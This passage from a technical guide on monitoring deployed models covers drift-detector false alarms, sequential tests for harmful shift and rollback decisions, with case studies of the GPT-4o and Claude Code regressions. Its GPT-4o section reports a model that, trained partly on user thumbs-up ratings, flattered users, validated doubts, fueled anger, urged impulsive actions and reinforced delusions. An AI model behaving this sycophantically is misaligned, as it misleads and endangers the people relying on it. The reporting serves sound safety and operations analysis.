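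This calculation assumes new data at every check. Many detectors instead compare a sliding window of recent cases with a fixed reference batch, so almost all the data stay the same from one check to the next. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that this makes the results highly correlated, and that a threshold designed for a single test gives only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. In their experiments the actual rate was orders of magnitude lower. Such a detector is also much less sensitive than the operator intended. They argue that operators should be able to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate, and describe methods that find the matching thresholds by simulation on the reference data.

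### Five detectors on unchanged data

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on Adult Income, a public dataset of about 30,000 census records with 14 variables, and counted the false alarms. Singh sampled each day's batch at random from the same records as the reference data, so every alarm was false. Singh tested the population stability index (PSI) with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a classifier trained to tell old records from new, and least-squares density difference (LSDD), which directly estimates the difference between two distributions. The table shows how many days had a false alarm, averaged over five repetitions, for the uncorrected version of each detector.

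| Batch size | PSI | KS | MMD | LSDD | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The stability index raised a false alarm every day when there were 50 records a day, but none when there were 300 or more. Singh recommends using it only with batches of more than about 200 records.

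A low false alarm rate is not useful if the detector also misses drift. Singh gradually shifted the age variable by 5 to 20 years and measured the share of drift days on which each detector raised an alarm. The KS test raised an alarm on 30% of drift days with the smallest shift and 90% with the largest, and its average time to the first alarm fell from 7.4 days to 2.0. MMD, which had looked excellent on unchanged data, did not detect any of the shifts. The classifier detected only shifts of 15 years or more.

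### Why the stability index fails on small batches

When nothing has changed, the bin shares qⱼ in the reference data and Pⱼ in the recent data differ only by chance, so their ratio is close to 1 and ln(Pⱼ/qⱼ) is approximately (Pⱼ − qⱼ)/qⱼ. Substituting this into the formula for the index gives

PSI ≈ Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ)² / qⱼ.

Multiplied by the batch size n, this is Pearson's chi-square statistic, the standard measure of the gap between observed and expected counts. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, use this result for a fixed reference population. With k bins and no drift, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is k − 1, so the average index is about (k − 1)/n. With ten bins, chance alone produces an average of 0.18 in batches of 50, just below the alarm threshold of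 0.2, and 0.09 in batches of 100. (If the reference batch is as small as the recent one, the average doubles.)

The same distribution predicts how many false-alarm days Singh should have found. For batches of 50, the index reaches 0.2 when a chi-square variable with 9 degrees of freedom reaches 10, which happens 35% of the time. The prediction for 14 variables treats them as independent and counts a day as a false alarm if any of them reaches the threshold.

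| Batch size | Chance of an alarm, one variable | Predicted days, one variable | Predicted days, any of 14 | Reported days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 10.5 | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.5 | 6.7 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 0.04% | 0.01 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | less than 0.001% | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 | 1.6 |

Singh does not say whether one variable was enough to trigger an alarm. If it was, the theory matches the result for batches of 50, but it does not explain the 29 alarm days at batch size 100 or the 12 at 150. Part of the gap comes from the chi-square approximation, which is poor in small samples. In simulations with ten bins and a threshold of 0.25, Potgieter and colleagues found false alarms in 0.86% of batches of 100, about three times the chi-square prediction. But tripling the predicted chance for each of Singh's variables would give about 16 alarm days at that batch size,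 well short of 29.

Variables with many categories are a more plausible cause. In the Adult Income data, country of origin has about 40 values. If the software gave each value its own bin, the index would average about 0.4 in batches of 100 and 0.2 in batches of 200, even without drift. That could cause alarms at batch sizes where the ten-bin calculation predicts almost none, though it would contradict the paper's description of ten equally filled bins. Either way, the minimum batch size depends on the number of bins and variables, so operators should not treat 200 as a universal minimum.

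A fixed threshold also misses real drift in large batches. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a moderate shift, with a true index of 0.1. With ten bins, the measured index reached the alarm threshold of 0.25 in 55% of batches of 50 but in only 0.03% of batches of 500. Yurdakul (2018) points out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that the usual cut-offs came into use without reference to the rates of false alarms or missed drift.

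With ten bins and a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold derived from the chi-square distribution is 21.7 divided by the batch size, or 0.43 for batches of 50 and 0.22 for batches of 100. For batches of 10,000 it is only 0.002, so trivial changes would trigger alarms. Potgieter and colleagues avoid this by having the operator first decide how much change is tolerable, for example 5 percentage points in any one category. Their test then raises an alarm only if the data show a larger change.

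### Inconsistencies in Singh's results

Singh's figures for the other detectors are harder to accept. Fourteen uncorrected KS tests a day should produce a false alarm on about 15 days out of 30, but the paper reports 0.4 at most. Even with a Bonferroni correction, the expected number is about 1.5. The KS test produces fewer false alarms when many cases share the same value, as they do in variables that code categories as numbers. That could explain a result somewhat below 1.5, but it is unlikely to explain a drop from 15 to 0.2.

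The paper also states that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but in its tables the corrected and uncorrected rows are identical for KS, MMD and LSDD at all ten batch sizes. One possible reason is that the "uncorrected" tests already included the correction by default. Singh lists the alibi-detect library among the tools used, and the library's documentation, Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.ks*, gives Bonferroni as the default for its KS detector.

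MMD and LSDD each make one comparison of whole records a day, so they don't need a correction for the number of variables. At a 5% level they should give about 1.5 false-alarm days, but the paper reports between 0 and 0.6. Singh also gives 0.05/14 as about 0.007, when it is 0.0036. Neither 0.007 nor 0.0036 would work well as a level for these two tests, because they use 100 random shuffles, which give p-values in steps of about 0.01.

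Theory and independent simulations support the finding that the stability index fails on small batches. The reported effect of the correction has no such support, and the very low false-alarm rates of KS, MMD and LSDD may be partly due to software settings.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

An ordinary significance test is valid when the operator fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeated checks by recalculating an ordinary lower confidence limit as the data grew to 1,000 observations. The limit should be wrong 10% of the time, but the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

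One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks, for example by giving half to the first check, a quarter to the second, and so on. The tenth check then gets less than 0.1% of the total, so it can hardly detect anything. Shrinking the shares more slowly helps, but it still wastes information because it doesn't account for the overlap between successive checks.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of limits that hold at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability. Their method also responds only to harmful changes. The operator chooses a loss, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, and a tolerance ε for how much the average loss may rise. From labeled data collected before deployment, the method computes an upper limit U on the model's original average loss. After each new outcome, it updates a lower limit Lₜ on the average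 loss since deployment, and it raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U + ε.

If the average loss has never risen by more than ε, an alarm can occur only when one of the two limits is wrong. Allowing each limit a 2.5% chance of error therefore keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%, however often the operator checks.

The guarantee requires a bounded loss and independent cases. A hospital that scores the same patient every hour would break the independence assumption, so it should count each patient once. The guarantee still holds if the population keeps changing and if labels arrive late or in batches.

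In tests with handwritten digits, the method raised no alarms on clean images. Of the distortions tested, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently increased errors by more than the tolerance of 10 percentage points. In a test on photographs with added fog, the loss measured how often a set of candidate answers missed the right one, and only the thickest fog consistently raised it enough to trigger an alarm. A general drift detector would probably have flagged the milder distortions too.

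The chosen loss determines what the method counts as harm. In the earlier ward example, monitoring the error rate with a tolerance of 5 points would trigger an alarm when the ward admitted sicker patients, even though the score was still right. It would trigger no alarm after the new treatment, which made the score wrong. The hospital could instead monitor the average of predicted risk minus outcome (1 for a transfer, 0 otherwise) among patients with an alert. This average would stay at zero with sicker patients and rise to 0.15 with the new treatment. The difference between predicted risk and outcome is bounded, so the same guarantee applies after rescaling.

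### Drift that starts late

Like DDM, the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas is slow to detect late drift because it averages over all predictions since deployment. If the error rate rises from 10% to 20% after 10,000 predictions, the overall average needs another 10,000 to reach 15%, even before any allowance for uncertainty. To solve this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. The guarantee then becomes an average run length of at least 1/δ, where δ is the error probability of each test. If δ is 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 steps, so the operator has to choose a much smaller δ.

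Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current expected loss instead of the average since deployment. Their method treats monitoring as a series of bets that the loss is above a limit ε. It starts with one unit of money and after each outcome multiplies it by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is the observed loss and λ sets the size of the bet. If the expected loss never exceeds ε, the bets are not expected to make money, and the probability that the total ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. An alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false.

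With ε at 15% and λ at 0.5, an error multiplies the money by 1.425 and a correct prediction by 0.925. At an error rate of 30%, the total typically reaches 20 after about 60 predictions. At 20%, it takes about 350. But if the model first makes 1,000 predictions at a 10% error rate, the bets lose almost all the money, and a later rise to 30% takes about 730 predictions to detect. Adjusting the bets over time reduces this loss. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) addresses the same problem in monitoring inputs, and notes that a common way of choosing the bets aims to match the best constant bet, which is a poor target when the shift comes late.

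### Monitoring harm with few labels or none

The method of Timans and colleagues needs a label after every prediction, which many operators do not get. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the first model's error on each case. Its estimates can be inaccurate as long as they rank most of the bad cases above the good ones. Using labeled data from before deployment, the operator sets a threshold above which the second model flags a case as a likely large error, and measures the share of cases it flags wrongly. In production, the method subtracts this share from the share of all cases flagged and allows a margin for uncertainty. The result is a lower limit on how common large errors are, and the method raises an alarm when that limit is too high.

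The false-alarm guarantee has the same form as that of Podkopaev and Ramdas, but it also assumes that wrong flags do not become more common in production. The operator can't check this assumption without labels. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of it in realistic data.

In tests on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Putting the estimated errors directly into the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas detected 67%, with 41% false alarms. On natural shifts, the new method detected only 48% of the harmful ones, though false alarms fell to 1.9%. These shifts came from using income classifiers trained on one US state's 2014 census data in other states and years. Like any method without labels, the new method would also miss the effect of the new treatment on the ward.

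*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to models that keep adapting to unlabeled data. It replaces the second model with the monitored model's own uncertainty, measured as 1 minus its highest predicted probability. The guarantee still holds if wrong flags become more common, as long as missed errors increase by at least as much. If the model becomes confidently wrong, the monitor would therefore be more likely to miss drift than to raise a false alarm.

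A few true labels remove the need for such assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small number of them with many labels produced by another model. Suppose the other model's labels imply an error rate of 8% overall, and 9% on the cases with true labels, where the real rate is 12%. Adding the 3-point difference to the overall 8% gives an estimate of 11%. This correction makes the estimate unbiased even if the other model is poor, although a better model gives faster alarms.

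In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a language model answering questions, using one true label and 15 artificial ones at each step. The running error rate exceeded the limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method that used only true labels did so at about step 530. In an image experiment, the error rate exceeded the limit at step 600, and the two methods raised alarms at about steps 760 and 800, respectively. The artificial labels therefore brought the alarms forward modestly. The label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the image experiment. By default, the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a hospital that wanted 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

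*WATCH* (2025) reduces unnecessary alarms by adapting to mild covariate shift. When a shift is too severe to adapt to, it is designed to distinguish concept drift from inputs unlike anything in the earlier data.

### The chance that an alarm is real

A low false-alarm rate does not mean that most alarms are real. Suppose harmful drift is present on 1 day in 200. The detector raises an alarm on 80% of those days and on 1% of the others. Out of 20,000 days, 100 have harmful drift, and 80 of them lead to an alarm. The other 19,900 days produce 199 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

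80 / (80 + 199) = 29%.

In general, if π is the share of days with harmful drift, s the chance of detecting it and f the false-alarm rate, the chance is

p = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Because harmful drift is rare, the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the daily false-alarm rate. With 14 uncorrected tests, that rate is 51%, and only 0.8% of alarms would be real. At a rate of 4.9%, about 8% would be real. Reducing the rate to 0.1% would raise the share to 80% if the tests still detected as much harmful drift, but in practice a stricter threshold also misses more of it.

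Another way to raise p is to test again on new data. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, two alarms in a row would be real 97% of the time. But if a lasting, harmless change caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause another, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. Labeling a random sample of recent cases is a better check than repeating the same input test.

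### When to act on a doubtful alarm

Let C be the cost of a needless rollback and B the harm that a justified one avoids, after subtracting the cost of the switch. Rolling back after an alarm gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It is better than doing nothing if

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C).

If C is 1 and B is 4, the bar is 20%. The alarm in the example has a 29% chance of being real, so rolling back is right even though about seven out of ten alarms are false. Over the 279 alarms, the operator would avoid 320 units of harm and cause 199. If B were only 2, the bar would be 33% and the same alarm would not justify a rollback. C should include indirect harms, such as the attention that staff lose to false alarms.

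The 29% is an average, and a strong alarm deserves more weight than a weak one. Suppose the ward's error rate is 15% in one week out of 200 and 10% in the others. A week with 19 errors then has a 10% chance of being one of the bad weeks. The chance is just over 21% with 21 errors and 64% with 25. If the ward's threshold for acting is a 20% chance, it should act at 21 errors but not at 19. An operator who records only whether an alarm occurred can't tell these cases apart.

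The calculation so far assumes that a rollback fixes every real problem. If only half of the harmful drift comes from updates that a rollback can undo, rolling back has about a 14% chance of helping, which is below the 20% threshold. In this example, an automatic rollback would be justified only if at least 70% of real alarms came from such updates.

An alarm is therefore a stronger reason to roll back when it comes soon after an update. Suppose that 1 update in 20 is harmful and the same detector raises an alarm the day after an update. The chance that the alarm is real is then 81% instead of 29%, and the problem is also much more likely to be one that a rollback can fix.

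## Finding out whether the model, the software around it or the world changed

An alarm soon after an update suggests that the update caused it, but something else may have changed in the same weeks. For example, a hospital ward may have started to admit different patients, or a laboratory feed may have failed. An operator can list recent changes, check the incoming data, and then test the older and current versions of the model on both archived and recent cases. The list and the data check come first because they take hours, whereas the test has to wait until the outcomes of the recent cases are known.

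### Recent changes and the data feed

The list should cover changes to anything that can affect an answer. For the hospital score, that includes the weights, the preprocessing code, the alert threshold, the servers, the systems that supply the inputs, and things outside the software, such as treatment guidelines. For each change, the operator notes when it started and which cases it reached. If new preprocessing code went only to the surgical wards and errors rose just as much on the medical wards, the code is probably not the cause.

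The list has to include changes made well before the alarm. In the CUSUM example, the alarm came in the fourth week after errors rose, and the label delay adds to that. A fault can also do little harm for weeks until another change spreads it to more users.

Customers of a language-model provider cannot see the provider's changes, but they can look for signs of them. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models every day when their knowledge ended. Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were also 16% longer, and its average score for the hypothetical reforms was 3.41 instead of 3.67. A model's account of itself is unreliable, but these simultaneous changes suggest that Anthropic served a different model or configuration under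 the same name. A customer who records the answer to such a question every day can see when a change may have happened.

To check the data feed, the operator looks for missing, late or endlessly repeated values, new codes and changed units. Software can catch some of these faults automatically, but a plausible wrong value is hard to detect without the original. Statistics can show that the inputs differ from last year's, but not that a record is wrong, so somebody has to compare a few dozen recent records with the source, such as the laboratory's own results. For the shop's assistant, this means opening the product pages it retrieved.

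The operator should check the feed for faults before comparing versions. A broken feed raises the errors of both versions on current cases, so the error rates look the same as they would after a change in the world. If there is a fault, the operator should repair the feed, fetch the correct inputs for the recent cases and score those.

### Two versions scored on two samples

To compare the old and new versions of the model, the operator needs two labeled samples. One comes from a time when the service worked well, with the inputs as the system stored them then, and the other is a random sample of current cases. Testing each version on both samples gives four error rates.

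Suppose the hospital score had an error rate of 8% when the hospital installed a new version. Some months later the rate is 12% and an alarm goes off. The four error rates might be:

| | Archived cases | Current cases |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | 8% | 15% |
| Current version | 6% | 12% |

The alarm is correct, because patients now get worse predictions than before. But rolling back would raise the error rate from 12% to 15%, or 30 more errors per 1,000 patients. The update improved the model, and something else has since made both versions less accurate.

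The same alarm could also come from these results:

| | Archived cases | Current cases |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | 8% | 9% |
| Current version | 11% | 12% |

In this case, rolling back would lower the error rate from 12% to 9%, preventing 30 errors per 1,000 patients. The live error rate rose from 8% to 12% in both cases, so even an alarm that follows an update can lead people to choose the wrong remedy.

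If E is the error rate, the rise splits into two parts:

E(current version, now) − E(older version, then) = [E(current version, now) − E(older version, now)] + [E(older version, now) − E(older version, then)].

The error rate rose 4 points in both tables, which is −3 + 7 in the first and 3 + 1 in the second. The first number in each sum is the update's effect on today's cases, the only part a rollback removes. The second is the effect of everything else on the older version's error rate. In the second table, a rollback would still leave the error rate 1 point above its original level.

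The choice between the two versions depends only on the column for current cases, but the archived cases help to locate the fault. If the operator runs the older version on the stored inputs with today's software, it should reproduce its old predictions and its 8% error rate. If its error rate on the same records is now 11%, the software around the model has changed, and restoring the old weights will not bring back the old performance.

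The comparison needs fewer labels when both versions score the same patients, because only the cases on which they disagree affect the result. Suppose the current sample in the first table has 1,000 patients. Only the older version is right about 40 of them, and only the current version is right about 70. The older version therefore makes 30 more errors, with a standard error of about √(40 + 70), or 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With separate samples of 1,000 patients for each version, the standard error would be about 15. With only 200 shared patients and the same proportions, the difference would be 6 errors with a standard error of 4.7, which is too uncertain to act on.

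An older model can make fewer errors and still give worse probabilities, so the operator can replace the error rate with another measure of harm. With a language model, the operator should also take the earlier precautions against noisy answers and a drifting judge, and send the questions through the product that people use.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, the cause was easy to find because the world had hardly changed over a weekend, so archived and current cases were practically the same. But the harmful version had scored better on the usual measures of quality.

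OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such an update. It first trains the model on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

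Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the effect. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem more simply to too much attention to short-term feedback. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

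Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and people in a small user trial seemed to like the new version. Some experts who tried the model by hand felt its behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version on the strength of the favorable results, despite the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

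For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that users in the trial preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too eager to continue the conversation and to validate the user, and three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. If this account is right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI implied in its post.

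OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal signals had made it clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

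A prompt change is a natural stopgap because an operator can make or reverse it in minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes its effect as more limited than that of further training, but it can still be large. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, compared a baseline prompt with a "factual" one. The factual prompt cut the number of sycophantic transcripts from GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, from 210 to 28 out of 390. With Grok 4.6, however, the failure rate on a separate measure, calibrated validation, rose from 26.4% to 40.0%. An operator who changes a prompt in a hurry has no time to discover such side effects, which is a good reason to follow the change with a tested version.

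The two-by-two comparison would not have protected OpenAI before the release, because the new version would have come out ahead on either user preference or daily return rates. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics look good.

### How safe the restored GPT-4o was

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it was also sycophantic, though less so. It dated from late March and was known internally as GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

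The company had seen signs of trouble in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases are not divided by model version, so we can't tell from the count how much safer GG was than HH, but it does show that the harm went beyond one bad update.

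Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, questioned the repair on May 8 in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025). He argued that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy, and asked what such tests would have shown. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives a sycophancy score for the version it withdrew or the one it restored, so outsiders had to rely on the company's description.

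OpenAI published sycophancy measurements when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the GPT-5 version that reasons at length 0.040, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, the main GPT-5 model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as a reward signal. The comparisons used GPT-4o as of August, which may differ from the version restored in April.

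Independent tests support this. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another language model play a user who was drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. They ran 14 such 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the ChatGPT interface and through the API, which other software uses to connect to the models. Research assistants graded each answer for behaviors such as flattery, escalation and reinforcement of delusions. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much negative behavior per turn as GPT-5. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn.

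The sample is small, and the graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 on the overall measures. The results also suggest that testing an older model through the API before restoring it may not show how it will behave in ChatGPT. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior through the API as in ChatGPT, although OpenAI offers that API version specifically for evaluating the chat model. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The results also changed over time. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative as positive behavior through the API, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

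None of these studies tested GG directly against HH. Together, they make it likely that GPT-4o remained much more sycophantic than its successor for months after the rollback, and that new training reduced sycophancy more than restoring the March version did. Restoring an even older version might not have solved the problem either. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more considerations for the user's position than against it, with no significant trend among models released since 2024. The earliest few models were moderately less sycophantic, but they were also much less capable.

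According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users objected. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Many people had good reasons to want GPT-4o back, such as work that depended on it, but their demand was not evidence that it was safer.

### Three product changes that looked like one decline

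A year after the GPT-4o rollback, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for weeks that it had become worse. The headline of Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, treats the episode as a single decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three separate changes in the product:

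| Change | In force (2026) | Effect | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Less thinking before each answer | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Faulty clearing of old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetful and repetitive work in resumed sessions | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

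Anthropic made the first change deliberately. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits, so Anthropic made it the default and announced the change in the program. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default.

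The second change contained a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear the old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour of inactivity, to make resuming cheaper. The faulty code instead cleared it on every later turn, so the model had less and less of that record as it worked. The error also prevented the system from reusing stored text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, which had seemed to be a separate problem.

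Anthropic released the third change together with Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. The new instructions limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that this instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed it in the next release.

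Anthropic reports that its API and the layer that runs the models were unaffected, so the weights were evidently not the problem. Restoring older weights would have left the effort setting, the faulty code and the length limits in place. The prompt is the clearest example, because going back from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6 inside the same product would have kept the instruction and the 3% loss it caused. A programmer who noticed worse code on April 17 would naturally have blamed Opus 4.7, which had been released the day before. To find this kind of fault, the operator has to run the same model with and without each change to the software. A quick first step is to compare the product with direct use of the API.

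An invented example shows why the three changes were hard to separate. Suppose Claude Code normally fails in 10% of sessions. The lower effort adds 2 points in the 80% of sessions that use the default, the faulty clearing adds 20 points in the 10% of sessions that people resume after an hour, and the length limits add 3 points everywhere. With Anthropic's dates, the overall failure rate would be:

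| Period | Active problems | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 4 | None | 10.0% |
| March 4 to 25 | Lower effort | 11.6% |
| March 26 to April 6 | Lower effort, faulty clearing | 13.6% |
| April 7 to 9 | Faulty clearing | 12.0% |
| April 10 to 15 | None | 10.0% |
| April 16 to 19 | Length limits | 13.0% |

A team that graded 200 sessions a week would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so it could easily mistake these figures for a vague, noisy decline and the six good days in April for luck. Dividing the sessions by type would help far more than grading more of them. In late March, resumed sessions would fail about 32% of the time and the others about 12%, and grading 100 sessions of each type would show that difference clearly.

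Anthropic's staff had trouble seeing the problem for similar reasons. The company began to investigate in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Staff initially could not reproduce the faults, either in their own use of the product or in tests. Two unrelated experiments made the clearing error harder to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. People who often resumed old sessions would still have had trouble after the April 7 remedy, because the clearing error remained for three more days. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get, and to test every change to the system prompt separately on each model.

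### Infrastructure faults and a missing workaround

In August and September 2025, Anthropic faced another set of overlapping faults, in the systems that run its models. Rollback fixed some of them because it restored earlier serving software and settings. Rolling back only the model's weights would have left the older weights running on the same faulty systems.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) first describes a routing error. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers sharply increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. Complaints also rose on August 29, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them to recent changes and did not immediately suspect the traffic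 change. Reversing that change might have lowered the share, but the original error would have remained. Anthropic instead corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix on September 18.

Averages were misleading here too. Once the system had sent a user's request to the wrong server, it was likely to send their next messages there as well. Some people therefore had consistently bad service while others noticed nothing, so conflicting reports about the same model on the same day could both be accurate. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, but on Amazon's platform the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18%.

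The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for AI. From August 25, it occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic identified the cause and rolled back the setting on September 2. The rollback succeeded easily because the earlier setting had worked and nothing else depended on the new one. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

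The third fault was an error in the software that translates the model's calculations for the chips. To choose each word, the server has to find the most probable tokens, and Anthropic used an approximate search because it was faster. The error sometimes made this search return completely wrong results, dropping even the most probable token. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related symptom, which also hid this error without their knowledge. In August 2025, they found what they took to be the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision. They fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround on August 26, and the hidden error then began to affect users.

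The fault was difficult to reproduce. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the result could depend on which calculations ran beforehand or whether debugging tools were on. A comparison of two versions on a handful of prompts could therefore have come out either way. Anthropic rolled back the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident log, listed the fault as resolved on September 9, then reported three days later that it also affected Claude Opus 3. Anthropic rolled back that model as well, and Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had been unable to reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4.

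InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a critic, Mike Hearn, who noticed an apparent lack of unit tests (checks on small pieces of code in isolation) and thought Anthropic's plans relied too heavily on broader evaluations. A test comparing the approximate search with an exact one would have targeted this fault directly, but it might still have missed an error that appeared only with certain batch sizes and settings.

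Rolling back stopped the harm, presumably by restoring the workaround, but the error in the translation software remained, and another code cleanup could have exposed it again. Anthropic therefore replaced the approximate search with an exact one, after finding that the exact search no longer slowed the service much, and began working with the team responsible for the translation software to fix the error.

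## Testing the older model on today's population

The two-by-two comparison of error rates shows which version makes fewer mistakes at the current alert threshold, but not whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% still have the outcome. Doctors often act on the predicted risk itself. An older version can give wrong probabilities for today's patients in several ways, some much easier to correct than others.

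### Correcting for a new outcome rate

Label shift is the simplest case because the error follows a formula. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with record x will need intensive care are

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)].

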